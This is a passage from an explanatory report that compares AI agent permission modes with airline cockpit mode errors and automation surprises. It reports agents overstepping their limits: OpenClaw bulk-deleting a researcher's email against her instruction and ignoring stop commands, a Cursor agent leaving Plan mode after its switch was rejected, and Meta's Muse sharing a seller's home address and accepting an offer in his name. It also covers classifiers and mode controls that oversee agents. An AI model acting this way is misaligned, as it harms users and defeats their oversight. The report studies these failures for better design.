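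Huang discusses two proposals for closing the gap. One, from Google DeepMind, would attach a statement of the agent's authority to each boundary in its plan. The statement would come from the larger task, not from an interpretation of the user's wording. At step 9, for example, it might allow one message about the new prices to the sales team, which would rule out the reply at step 11. This would work well for a planned email but would do little about work the agent doesn't recognise as a separate part of its plan, such as deleting an old file while tidying up. It also requires someone to specify the intended outcome precisely. Huang adopts the view from DeepMind's framework that a user who can't do this has given the agent a licence rather than a task, and thinks this describes most open-ended use of agents.

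The other proposal, by Engin and Hand, would track how much authority an agent accumulates and whether the total is approaching a dangerous threshold. This fits the case of the leaked discounts better, because the risk there comes from combining access to confidential terms with the ability to write to outsiders. The threshold is hard to set, though. Nearly every useful office agent can read confidential files and send messages, so a low threshold would interrupt ordinary work, and a high one might miss the leak.

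Limiting what the agent can access is less ambitious but easier to enforce. Microsoft controls its agent's access to resources separately from whether the agent must ask before acting. The agent needs access to act, and also approval if the mode requires it. If the agent in the supplier session could only send email within the company, it couldn't answer the outside supplier at step 11, regardless of which rule determined its autonomy level. However, the restriction would inconvenience a user who did want the agent to write to suppliers.

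### The level in force and the believed level

The level in force is the one that governs the agent's next step. It depends on the rule, on which task the software treats as active, and on any standing approvals. The believed level is the one the user thinks is in force. It depends on what they chose, what they remember and what they have seen the agent do.

J3016 determines only which level is in force. A person's role depends on the design of the feature, regardless of what they are doing. A driver who stops watching the road while using cruise control is still the driver, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the person who must take over. An engineer or a court can use the standard to determine what someone's role was, but it can't ensure that the person knew their role.

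If the user believes the level is stricter than the one in force, the agent goes ahead while the user expects it to ask for approval. If the user believes the level is looser, the agent waits for an answer while the user assumes the work is getting done. Waiting usually only causes a delay, but an action that the user expected to approve may be impossible to undo.

None of the rules by itself ensures that the agent acts at the level the user expects. If the agent acts freely for the whole session, a user who assumes that it will ask before using email is wrong from step 9 onwards. If the current task's level applies, the expected and actual levels differ whenever the user and the software put a boundary in different places. For example, if the new level starts only at step 11, the user is wrong at steps 9 and 10. If the strictest level so far applies, a user who asks about a fourth supplier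 expects the agent to research freely again, but it stops and asks at step 12. After a standing approval at step 10, the user may think they have approved only messages to colleagues, when the agent can write to anyone.

The level an agent acts at can differ from the level the user believes is set, even when the user has stated the rule clearly and the task hasn't changed. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she said so. The agent's memory system lost the instruction, and it began deleting messages in bulk. She sent it several commands to stop from her phone, but it continued until she shut the process down. She believed the level was "ask first", but it had become "act freely" in the middle of the task.

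In each of these cases, the level in force depends on something the user can't directly see, such as where the software placed a boundary, how broadly it recorded an approval, or whether the agent still has an instruction in memory. More accurate software would reduce mismatches, but the user would still have to find out which level it had applied. Asking first at every step comes closest to keeping the level the user assumes equal to the level in force, because each request reminds the user of the latter. Even then, a user who thinks that approving step 1 has approved the whole job may leave and come back to find the agent still waiting at step 2.

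## Mode errors and automation surprises in the cockpit

Being wrong about the autonomy level in force is much like a pilot being wrong about the mode of an airliner's automation. The automation has many *modes*, states that determine how it behaves and what a given input does. A pilot who is wrong about the mode can enter the number they intended and still get a dangerous result. In the 1980s, as new airliners relied increasingly on computers and screens, researchers began to study how pilots lose track of the mode.

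### What a flight management system does

A *flight management system* helps pilots plan a route, navigate and monitor the flight's progress, and can fly the aircraft along the planned path. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), a report for NASA, describes how pilots use the one in the Boeing 737-300. Pilots give it instructions in two places. Each pilot has a small keyboard and screen for entering the route and the altitudes and speeds along it. A separate control panel has buttons that select modes and knobs that set targets for speed, heading (compass direction), altitude and *vertical speed* (the rate of climb or descent).

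Some modes are more automatic than others. In the most automatic ones, the aircraft follows the whole programmed route, climbing, turning and descending without further instructions. In intermediate modes, it follows only the targets that pilots set on the panel. Heading-select mode, for example, turns the aircraft to the chosen heading, and level-change mode takes it to the chosen altitude. Pilots use these modes to make quick changes, such as when a controller tells them to turn. They can also switch the automation off and fly by hand.

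Separate modes control turning, climbing and descending, and engine power, so several are active at once. A typical airliner has about 25 modes in total, according to Boeing researchers quoted in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008).

Speed is the hardest part to follow. An aircraft's speed depends on its engine power and the angle of its nose. At constant power, it slows down when the nose rises and speeds up when the nose drops. The automation can therefore hold a speed in two ways. In some modes, the *autothrottle*, which controls engine power, adjusts it as needed. In others, the power stays fixed and the *autopilot*, which steers the aircraft, raises or lowers the nose. A pilot who doesn't know which method is in use can't predict what will happen when the aircraft starts to descend.

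The active modes appear as short text labels, called flight mode annunciations, on the main display in front of each pilot. On some aircraft, a green box surrounds a new label for a few seconds. The labels name the modes but don't show everything the aircraft will do next. To predict that, a pilot has to combine the labels with the targets on the panel, the programmed route and knowledge of each mode's rules.

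### Four terms for what goes wrong

A *mode error* is an action that would be right in the mode the operator believes is active but is wrong in the actual mode. Typing a password with Caps Lock on is an everyday example. *Mode awareness* is the operator's knowledge of the current mode and of what the machine will do next in it. An *uncommanded transition* is a mode change that the operator did not directly order. An *automation surprise* occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect.

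A 2007 incident illustrates the differences. According to the captain's report, which Rosenkrans quotes, a Boeing 737 was turning to a heading of 325 degrees in heading-select mode when it hit turbulence from an aircraft ahead. An uncommanded transition put it in control wheel steering mode, and it turned past its assigned heading. Neither pilot noticed the mode change, so they had lost mode awareness. The automation surprise came when a controller told them to correct their heading, by which time they were about 70 degrees off course. They had not made a mode error in the usual sense, because neither had given the automation an instruction meant for a different mode.

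Any of the four can occur without the others. Uncommanded transitions happen on every normal flight, such as the change to altitude-hold mode at the end of a climb. Pilots usually expect them. A pilot can lack mode awareness for a long time during a quiet flight without doing anything wrong.

A surprise can occur even when the right mode is active. One crew in Sarter and Woods's research had programmed a cruising altitude of 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to stay at 29,000 and they didn't update the computer. They had selected the correct mode but didn't know that the old entry would keep the descent from starting. When they reached the point where the aircraft should have begun to descend, it didn't, and their speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before they found out why. They then started the descent themselves, and the aircraft went down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its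 planned path.

Writers on aviation often use *mode confusion* to mean either a wrong belief about which mode is active or a poor understanding of how that mode works. The distinction matters for prevention because a clearer mode label might help a pilot who has the wrong mode in mind, but would do little for one who knows the mode and misunderstands it.

### From word processors to autopilots

Psychologists first studied mode errors in people using fairly simple computer programs, such as word processors. These programs do nothing until the user acts and change mode only when the user changes it, so a mode error in them is always something the user does, such as typing text that the program treats as a command. The user can usually see the result quickly and undo it. The psychologist Donald Norman explained that a designer could deliberately produce such errors by having people do the same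 thing differently in different modes.

Sarter and Woods (1995), in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, argued that modern automation had created new kinds of mode problem. A flight management system changes mode when the pilot tells it to, but also when the aircraft reaches a target or approaches an unsafe state. Suppose a pilot using vertical-speed mode sets a climb so steep that the aircraft would become too slow. The system reverts to level-change mode, which keeps the speed safe by letting the rate of climb change. This may well prevent an accident, but a pilot who misses the change will wonder why the aircraft is no longer climbing at the rate they set.

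In the cockpit, a mode error can also occur when the pilot does nothing. In a word processor, losing track of the mode causes no harm until the user types something. But an airliner can fly itself from take-off to landing, so a pilot who doesn't know that the mode has changed may fail to intervene when they should. The effects of a wrong setting may also take much longer to appear than they do on a computer screen.

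Mode awareness also has to include knowing what will end the current mode. Pilots have other work to do and can't watch the mode labels continuously, so they need to predict when a change is likely and check the labels then.

Pilots can also change the mode indirectly, by doing something for another reason. Sarter and Woods describe an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft was in a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle and the angle of the nose controls the speed. A pilot could select this mode by pulling the altitude knob, but setting a lower altitude also selected it if the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude. The pilot apparently didn't realise the aircraft was that close, and so had no reason to expect the new altitude to change the mode. The crew discovered the problem about ten seconds before impact,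 too late to recover with the engines at idle.

Although the pilot at Bangalore turned the knob deliberately, the mode change was uncommanded because the pilot was selecting an altitude, not a mode. Pilots in 1990 had to remember traps like this, which designers can look for before an aircraft flies, for example by checking the mode rules with formal mathematical methods.

### What pilots reported

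Early surveys showed that automation surprises were common. Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, surveyed Boeing 757 pilots in 1986 and again a year later, receiving 166 responses the first time and 133 the second. *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues in Commercial Aircraft* (Vakil and Hansman, 2000) reproduces his results. Among pilots with more than a year's experience on the aircraft, about 55% agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20% agreed that they still did not understand some of its modes and features.

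Sarter and Woods sent 887 of one airline's 737-300 pilots a questionnaire asking what the surprises were, and 135 replied. They averaged 944 hours on the aircraft, and their ratings were similar to Wiener's. The largest group of problems, with 63 reports, involved the modes that control a programmed climb or descent. Another 54 reports involved entries that the computer rejected, mainly because the airline was using three versions of the software that required different formats. There were 28 reports of uncommanded transitions, most often from vertical-speed to level-change mode. Only 15% replied, and pilots who remembered a surprise were probably more likely to reply, so the survey is a good guide to the kinds of problem pilots had but not to how often they had them.

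Sarter found similar results when observing ten crews of experienced pilots learning to fly the 737-300 over fifteen simulator sessions. The pilots learned routine operations fairly quickly, and few had trouble with them after the early sessions. Even near the end of training, many could not explain how different parts of the system would interact in an unfamiliar situation. They also had trouble keeping track of mode changes they had not commanded. For example, when the aircraft levelled off, it changed to altitude-hold mode, and the pilots had to select a climb mode again before it would go any higher.

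Incident reports show that these problems also occurred on actual flights. Vakil and Hansman describe a search of a US database of voluntary reports from 1990 to 1994, in which researchers found 184 reports about crews and automation. The most common perceived causes were programming errors, problems with mode transitions and poor understanding of the automation. About 63% of the reports involved altitude or speed. However, the researchers chose search terms that would find mode problems, so we can't tell from the results what share of all incidents these problems caused. Pilots may also have reported altitude errors more readily, because controllers' radar measures altitude more precisely than position.

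### The simulator study

Surveys can reveal only the problems that pilots have noticed. Sarter and Woods therefore tested 20 airline pilots, one at a time, on a simulated flight of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the 737-300 and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated aircraft. The other six had nearly finished training and had no such experience. An instructor acted as both co-pilot and air traffic controller, and an observer recorded what the pilot did and asked questions during quiet periods.

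Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks, such as changing the route, but the pilots as a group did much worse on several tasks that required them to understand or predict the automation.

| Task or question | Result |
|---|---|
| Explain how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots | 4 of 20 gave the full procedure |
| Predict the two main autothrottle labels during take-off | 5 of 20 named both, 12 named one and 3 named neither |
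| Give the altitude at which go-around mode, for abandoning a landing, becomes available | 5 of 20 knew |
| Explain how to leave approach mode once the aircraft is following the runway's radio signals | 3 of 20 knew all three ways and 7 knew none |
| Activate a mode after entering new targets | 5 of the 6 new pilots and 2 of the 14 experienced pilots forgot at least once |
| Set a lower altitude before selecting approach mode | 3 of the 6 new pilots and 5 of the 14 experienced pilots forgot |

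When a pilot abandons a take-off, the automation can reverse the obvious response. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle moves the levers to take-off power, so if the pilot pulls them back at 40 knots without disconnecting the autothrottle, it pushes them forward again. Sixteen pilots did not mention disconnecting it. When the researchers asked about this, three realised their mistake, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand to be safe. One of the four who gave the right answer was only following what he took to be the standard procedure and didn't know why it was necessary. The pilots only described what they would do, so some might have done better or worse in a real emergency.

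In another test, the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and two indications disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong, although they were looking directly at the display. The researchers didn't measure these delays exactly, but the result suggests that a missing indication is a poor warning.

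Experience helped with some tasks. All six new pilots failed to predict what would happen if they set too steep a climb in vertical-speed mode, compared with five of the fourteen experienced ones. But experienced pilots were also unaware of some gaps in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said afterwards. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots who rely on a few familiar methods may not discover such gaps, which would mean surveys understate the problem.

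The failure rates would not apply to ordinary flights, because the study was small and the researchers designed the flight around problems that their earlier work had revealed. But the study does show that competent, qualified pilots could handle routine work and still misunderstand the automation in a rare emergency.

In a 1995 experiment, other researchers tested uncommanded transitions more directly by changing the vertical mode during simulated flights without any action by the pilots. The display showed each change in the normal way. According to Rosenkrans, 11 of 12 pilots deviated significantly from the intended path. Boeing researchers found that pilots missed 30 to 40% of the mode changes on the display, and later studies tracked pilots' eyes to see how they used the display.

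Sarter and Woods later studied the Airbus A320, the first airliner with a fully digital fly-by-wire system, in which computers carry the pilots' commands to the control surfaces. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998), Woods and Sarter brought together findings from their whole series of investigations and concluded that the surprises resulted from poor coordination between crews and automation, and were more than a collection of separate faults. They particularly wanted manufacturers to simplify indirect mode changes.

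### Trouble between intermediate levels

Sarter and Woods found that pilots frequently had trouble when they moved up or down between intermediate levels of automation, not only when they took over from the machine. After these changes, the aircraft was still flying itself, but under a different set of targets and rules. Discussions of automation often focus on the takeover instead.

In a typical case, an aircraft was following a programmed descent when a controller told the crew to level off or turn, so they selected a simpler mode from the panel. After complying, they wanted to resume the programmed descent but weren't sure whether reselecting the original mode would put them back on the planned path. Pilots described problems of this kind in eleven of the survey reports. Another ten concerned uncertainty about which target was active. For example, the altitude on the panel could override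 the programmed one, so the aircraft would stay at cruising altitude if the pilots forgot to set a lower altitude there before the planned descent.

In the simulator study, when the instructor asked for an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, 79% of the experienced pilots reprogrammed the more automatic mode. They said they had enough time to do this, and that switching to a simpler descent mode and back would make it harder to keep track of modes and targets. Most of the new pilots chose the simpler mode. Close to the ground, the experienced pilots usually preferred the panel, because typing into the computer would take their eyes off the flight for too long. They chose a level of automation partly by how much work it would take to change it.

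Controllers mostly ask for such changes during climbs and descents, when pilots are already busy. Wiener used the term "clumsy automation" for automation that helps least when people need it most.

It is less certain that intermediate changes cause more trouble than the change to manual flight. The survey asked about the flight management system, and the simulator did not allow pilots to fly by hand below 1,000 feet, so neither was a good way to find problems with manual flight. The researchers also didn't compare how often pilots made each kind of change. They did show that pilots can still have trouble when the level of automation changes but the automation stays on. This is relevant to AI agents because most of their permission modes are intermediate levels.

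### Strasbourg, 1992

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 belonging to the French airline Air Inter crashed into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes a late change of plan. The crew had intended to approach from the opposite direction and then circle round to land. A controller warned them that this would mean waiting for three departing aircraft, so they agreed to a different approach. The controller guided them by radar to its start, and they began their descent in about the right place.

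RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg* gives the aircraft's rate of descent as 3,300 feet a minute, when about 800 would have been normal. The aircraft hit a mountain at 2,620 feet, where it should have been at 4,300.

The crew may have set the right number in the wrong mode. Sarter and Woods describe an aircraft on which pilots used the same small display to set either a vertical speed or an angle of descent, depending on its mode. On that display, 2,500 feet a minute and 2.5 degrees looked almost the same. At Strasbourg, the corresponding figures would have been 3,300 feet a minute and 3.3 degrees. At 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is about 800 feet a minute, the normal rate for this approach. If the crew thought they were setting an angle while the display was set to vertical speed, the aircraft would have descended about four times as fast as they intended.

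This would have been a mode error of the kind psychologists had already found in simple devices. It required only that one control have two meanings and that the crew have the wrong one in mind, so it could occur without an uncommanded mode change.

The investigators did not establish that this happened. Rosenkrans quotes a passage that attributes the descent to an unintentional command by a crew who believed they had selected another vertical mode, but RVS notes that the commission reached no definitive explanation of the rate of descent. The commission also did not rule out a fault in the autopilot's control unit. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* reproduces the commission's conclusion that the design of the controls for the vertical modes could have contributed to the accident.

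The commission also examined the crew's competence, how they worked together, the airline's procedures and air traffic control. The captain had flown 8,806 hours, but only 162 on the A320. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots when they are too close to the ground. French regulations did not require one, and Air Inter had decided against it because of frequent false alarms. According to Flight International, this was the main reason for a later prosecution, which ended in acquittals. Airbus also faced charges over the design of the autopilot controls, which it has since changed.

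### San Francisco, 2013

The crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 involved a change in speed control that the pilots did not intend. On 6 July 2013, the Boeing 777 struck a seawall at San Francisco International Airport, and three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the official account, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, in 2014.

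The aircraft was much too high five nautical miles from the runway. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected flight-level-change mode, which takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel. The aircraft was already below that altitude, 3,000 feet, so the automation began a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. According to the NTSB, this switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. The crew now had to watch the speed and add power themselves.

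The crew could have restored automatic speed control without knowing that they had lost it. Asiana's procedure for this type of approach was to switch off both pilots' flight directors, which display steering guidance, at the same time. According to AINonline's *Asiana 214*, this would have reset the autothrottle and cleared the hold. The pilot called for the flight director to be turned off, but the crew did not switch both off at the same time.

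The accident combined several problems that Sarter and Woods had described. The climb was an automation surprise, because the pilot had selected the mode to descend. The change to HOLD was an uncommanded transition. The pilot caused it by moving the levers to reduce power, but had not asked the autothrottle to stop controlling the speed. The crew's later failure to add power in time fits the extended idea of mode error, in which people who have lost track of the mode fail to do something it requires.

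The NTSB identified several causes besides mode error. Its statement of probable cause, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, lists the crew's poor management of the descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to abandon the landing. The NTSB also listed the complexity of the automation and the pilots' poor communication about it as contributing factors. It found that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described the systems inadequately, which "increased the likelihood of mode error".

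Training in manual flying was another concern. In the presentation *Operational Factors*, NTSB investigators noted that Asiana's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and that the pilot flying was experienced but lacked critical flying skills. Mode confusion explains why the crew could have expected the autothrottle to protect them, but not why they failed to check the airspeed. Either better mode awareness or closer attention to the airspeed might have prevented the accident.

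### When surprises are most likely

Woods and Sarter found that the potential for automation surprises is greatest when three conditions coincide:

- The automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction from its user.
- The user's understanding of how it works in different situations has gaps.
- It gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

These conditions make surprises more likely, but not all of them have to be present for a surprise to occur. If the Strasbourg crew did set a number in the wrong mode, for example, the automation was carrying out an instruction they had just given it. The conditions were found among trained pilots and may not apply in the same way to people who use AI agents.

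The conditions can also reinforce each other. Pilots who receive little feedback have few opportunities to correct a mistaken idea of how the automation works. That mistaken idea makes uncommanded transitions harder to predict, so pilots don't look at the display when one occurs. Woods and Sarter considered the mode labels especially weak feedback, because they show the current settings but very little about what comes next. They also doubted that telling pilots to watch the labels more closely would solve the problem. One pilot told them that changes could always "sneak in unless you stare at it".

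Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discovered their misunderstandings when the aircraft did something unexpected, rather than from displays of the automation's state. For example, the aircraft might fly past the point where it should have started to descend, or continue through the altitude where it should have levelled off. Crews usually still had time to recover, but the crew at Bangalore had only about ten seconds.

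## How the level changes during a session

The autonomy level can change during a session because the user, the agent or the surrounding software changes it, because an earlier approval covers more than the user expected, or because a restriction stops working. In each case, the user may see only that the agent has done something it apparently had no permission to do.

To explain an unexpected action, one can compare the settings, approvals and instructions in place just before it with those the user remembers. If they had changed without the user noticing, the level changed. If they hadn't changed and prohibited the action, the agent exceeded its level. If they had allowed the action all along, the user was wrong about the level. A clearer display might help a user who is wrong about the level, but it wouldn't stop an agent from exceeding it.

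### How users change the level

In a terminal, a Claude Code user changes the permission mode by pressing Shift+Tab, and a status bar shows the new mode. According to Anthropic, the first press from auto mode switches to manual mode. Further presses switch to accept-edits mode, plan mode and then back to auto mode, without a confirmation prompt. If the user has enabled the mode that skips nearly all checks, they pass through it between plan mode and auto mode.

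Shift+Tab normally leaves plan mode, but when the agent has finished a plan and is waiting for approval, pressing it approves the plan and the agent starts editing. A user who wants to back out has to press Escape first. This makes it easy to commit a mode error by approving a plan while trying to leave plan mode.

Users can also change the mode while answering a different question. In manual and accept-edits modes, Claude Code asks before running most shell commands. When auto mode is available, one answer both approves the command and switches the whole session to auto mode. Approving a finished plan also changes the mode. One option lets the user review each edit, and another starts auto mode. The labels make this clear, but a user who only meant to approve the plan may not think about the rest of the session.

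Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has Plan and Agent modes, which determine whether the agent should make changes, and separate "run modes", which determine what needs approval. Cursor's *Run Modes* lists three:

- Auto-review, the default, immediately runs anything on the user's *allowlist*, a list of actions that don't need approval. It runs other shell commands in a *sandbox*, which limits the files and network connections they can reach, and a classifier reviews whatever can't run there.
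- Allowlist has no classifier and suits users who want predictable behaviour from a short list of trusted actions.
- Run Everything never asks.

In May 2026, Cursor stopped offering new users a mode that asked for approval every time, and a week later it made Auto-review the recommended default. Users who want to be asked every time can still choose Allowlist and leave the list empty.

A Cursor user can change the run mode by approving one command. In *Run mode not respected*, a thread on the company's forum, a user complained that the approval prompt had a pre-ticked box labelled "Enable Auto-review". Clicking "Run" and leaving the box ticked changed the run mode everywhere. The person who replied, apparently a member of Cursor's staff, conceded that this didn't make consent clear enough, but pointed out that Auto-review still checks risky commands. The user's own click changed the level,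 much as a pilot's altitude setting changed the mode at Bangalore.

In Codex, the user can switch modes during a session by typing /permissions, according to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes another setting, which lets a separate reviewer agent answer in the user's place when Codex asks to go beyond its sandbox. If the reviewer refuses, Codex has to find a safer method or ask the user. OpenAI calls the change "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because Codex can't reach any more files or network connections than before. The swap still raises the autonomy level as defined here, because Codex can do more before it has to involve the user.

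The mode may not apply to some actions. Microsoft's *Run modes*, which covers the agent that repairs cloud services, says the agent sends emails and Teams messages based on its own reasoning and the customer's instructions, apparently even in Review mode. Customers who want to approve these messages have to add a rule for those tools. A customer who chose Review mode expecting to approve every email would be wrong about the agent's autonomy level, even though nothing had changed.

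### When people choose to switch

*Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) studied when people want to change how much control they have during a single task. After some practice positions, eight chess club members each played one full game with an AI partner. On every turn, the player chose one of two ways to share the move. In "brain" mode, the player named a type of piece, such as a knight, and the AI decided how to move it. In "hand" mode, the AI named the type of piece and the player made the move. The AI played like an intermediate human club player, but the players didn't know how good it was.

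The researchers left out opening moves and positions where one side had clearly won. In the remaining 381 choices, players switched modes 133 times. They tended to switch in more critical positions, and their gaze covered more of the board before they switched. Several said in interviews that they chose hand mode when they had too many options or didn't know what to do, and brain mode when they needed to protect a valuable piece. Some wanted more control after the AI made moves they considered bad. Only three of the eight players behaved as they had predicted before the game.

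Moves after a switch were about a tenth of a pawn worse on average, but this may be because players switched in harder positions. The researchers also suggest that choosing a mode every turn was tiring, which could explain why players didn't switch more often. The researchers describe switching as rare, but players switched on about a third of the turns analysed.

Nargund and colleagues also trained a model to predict, at each second of a turn, whether the player would switch. Using behaviour such as gaze and facial expression, it had an F1 score of 0.65 and an accuracy of 60.5%. Adding information about the chess position raised the accuracy to 64.7% but lowered the F1 score to 0.63. These results are weak, because players kept the same mode on about 65% of the turns in this part of the data, so always predicting "no switch" would have been about as accurate. This comparison is rough because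 longer turns counted for more in the model's score.

The study had only eight chess players, too few to show how often people in general would switch. The players also had to choose a mode every turn, while an office worker may not think about an agent's permission mode for an hour. Still, the study shows that the amount of control people want can change within a single task, so even software that found every task boundary correctly would miss some of the moments when a user wanted to change the level.

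### When the agent or its software changes the level

A Cursor user reported in a forum post titled *I can't believe this bug is back again* that an agent had switched itself out of Plan mode. The user was running Claude Opus 4.6 in a version of Cursor from April 2026. The agent had saved a plan and asked a question about the scope of the work. After the user answered, the agent replied that the plan already covered the answer and that it was switching to Agent mode to carry out the plan.

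According to the post, the tool for switching modes returned a message that the user had rejected the switch and that the agent should not try again. But the next automatic message said the agent was now in Agent mode and should continue with the task. The user then told the agent to switch back.

The agent had mistaken an answer about the plan for permission to start work, a misreading similar to those in Lim and Neo's coding sessions. Cursor had instructed the agent not to make changes in Plan mode, but also to be proactive about switching to the best mode, which may have encouraged the misreading. It would have done no harm if the rejection had worked. If the report is accurate, the software changed the mode anyway, so the level itself changed and the agent could start editing without breaking any rule.

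This is one user's account of one session. The post's title also mentions damage to files, but the user reports stepping in before the agent changed any. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, makes the account more credible. According to the reply, the company was already tracking this class of bug and had seen several similar reports, but had no date for a fix. The rejection and the mode change may have conflicted because of their timing, the reply suggested. Engineers could have traced the fault from the message's ID, but the user declined to provide it, so the thread doesn't confirm the cause.

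Another user in the thread reported that for weeks the agent had been starting work in Plan mode without any visible switch. The same bug could have changed the mode without announcing it, or the agent could have exceeded an autonomy level that hadn't changed. A user who sees only the edits can't tell which. The reply recommended turning off automatic mode switching and adding "stay in plan mode" to answers until a fix arrived. Users would then rely partly on their own wording to keep the agent in a mode they had already selected.

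Some products also change the level automatically by design. When Claude Code's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the agent starts asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action the agent asks about. An administrator can also turn off auto mode for a whole organisation, including in sessions already running. The pause and the administrator's change resemble the uncommanded transitions that pilots experience, but they make the agent ask more often, so a user who misses one is more likely to be delayed than to lose data. The return to auto mode is riskier, because a user who approves one action may not realise that the agent will then stop asking for approval.

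Anthropic tries to prevent the agent from raising its own autonomy level. By default, the classifier blocks Claude Code from sending keystrokes to its own interface, which it treats as the agent changing its own permissions. Cursor, by contrast, encourages users to have the agent write approval rules. For example, a user can ask to approve every command that goes to Amazon's cloud service, and the agent will edit its own permissions file. This is convenient, and the user did request the change, but the rule may be wrong if the agent misunderstands the request.

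### When an earlier approval reaches too far

A user can raise the agent's autonomy level with a standing approval and discover only later how much it covered. In September 2026, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's new personal agent, Muse, manage his Facebook Marketplace listings as an experiment. On 27 September he posted that Muse had given people his address and accepted a very low price, and that a buyer had come to his home before Muse told him anything. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, a Czech news report, reproduces the post.

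Robb had listed a keyboard for 15 Canadian dollars, according to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, which describes his screenshots. Lautier, in *L'IA Muse de Meta envoie un parfait inconnu chez cet utilisateur*, reports that Muse agreed to sell it for 10. Mint later gave the offer as $600, which is probably a mistake, since it is far above the listed price and wouldn't fit Robb's complaint about a low offer. Mint's article also mentions a price display error, which may explain the figure.

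The buyer reached Robb's building at about 9:15 in the evening. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb knew nothing about the visit. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then sent an apology in Robb's name and told him what had happened.

Robb initially said he had entered his address as the pickup location but had never allowed Muse to share it with buyers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian. He also said Muse had negotiated without his approval. David Singleton, an executive at Meta's AI division, responded that the company had investigated similar complaints and found that Muse was following direct instructions and asking for permission properly.

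SMARTmania reports that Robb added a detail after going through the records with Meta's staff. Muse had asked for permission to message Marketplace buyers, either once or permanently, and he had chosen "Allow Always". The messages followed a template that included the pickup address. Robb had still expected Muse to ask him before accepting a particular offer. Meta said it had found no breach of its privacy controls and, according to Robb, promised to explain the permission more clearly.

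On this account, the level changed before the evening of the sale, when Robb chose "Allow Always". He knew he had chosen it, but he didn't realise that permission to send messages would let Muse make a deal, since people on Marketplace agree prices and pickups by message. He had a task in mind, but the software recorded permission for an operation, which is the mismatch Huang describes. Whether Muse stayed within its level depends on what the prompt said, and Meta's promise to clarify the prompt suggests that a reasonable user could have misunderstood it.

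Muse's own explanation was less favourable to Meta. According to Politis' *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα*, Muse told Robb that it had wrongly concluded it could send buyers the address because he had provided it and separately approved automatic replies, and that it had never asked for consent. An AI model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but this one is consistent with the other accounts. It also shows how an agent could combine two narrow approvals into a much broader one that the user never considered.

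Withdrawing an approval may not undo its effects. In the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto said that users can cut off an agent's access to personal data later, but can't take back what it has already seen. They also can't take back an address that the agent has sent to a stranger.

### How readily people grant standing approvals

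Robb's choice was common, judging by an experiment on data sharing. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 adults in the United States and removed two for invalid responses. The participants imagined training a personal assistant that handled requests such as booking travel. They answered 20 questions about whether it could share particular pieces of their data with the tools it used. For each, they could always share the data, share it but be asked next time, refuse but be asked next time, or never share it.

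Wu and colleagues report that 95.1% of participants gave a standing approval by choosing "always share" at least once. They also give this figure as 82.8%, which matches their result for questions where the assistant asked only for data it needed. Participants chose "always share" in only 33.8% of decisions overall, and the proportion ranged from 55.6% for entertainment to 22.2% for finance. For email used at work, they chose "always share" 27.7% of the time and preferred to share just once 53.6% of the time.

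Many participants also approved more than the task required. A quarter of the questions included data that the assistant didn't need. Only 3.0% of participants never shared unnecessary data, while 18.7% made the right choice for at least 90% of the data they saw. When participants wrongly believed that data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. They overshared even though the researchers had asked them about privacy at the start to make them more cautious, and had warned them in every question that the assistant or its tools might collect too much.

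People might be more careful with their own bank details than with those in an imagined scenario, or less careful when they are busy and want to finish a job. The study covered only data sharing, which is one part of what Robb's approval allowed, so it can't show how many people would let an agent accept offers or send email without asking. But it shows that people often grant standing approvals without correctly judging what a task requires, which would also be a problem when an agent moves on to new work.

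Wu and colleagues propose software that learns from the past decisions of a user and similar people, then grants or refuses permission automatically. Their model correctly predicted 85.1% of participants' choices. Such software would interrupt users less often, but it could approve access to data that the user had never made a decision about.

### When a restriction stops having effect

According to Huang, OpenClaw had lost the instruction to wait for approval when it deleted email belonging to the Meta researcher Yue. If so, the agent's autonomy level changed because the restriction was gone, not because the agent disobeyed an instruction it could still read.

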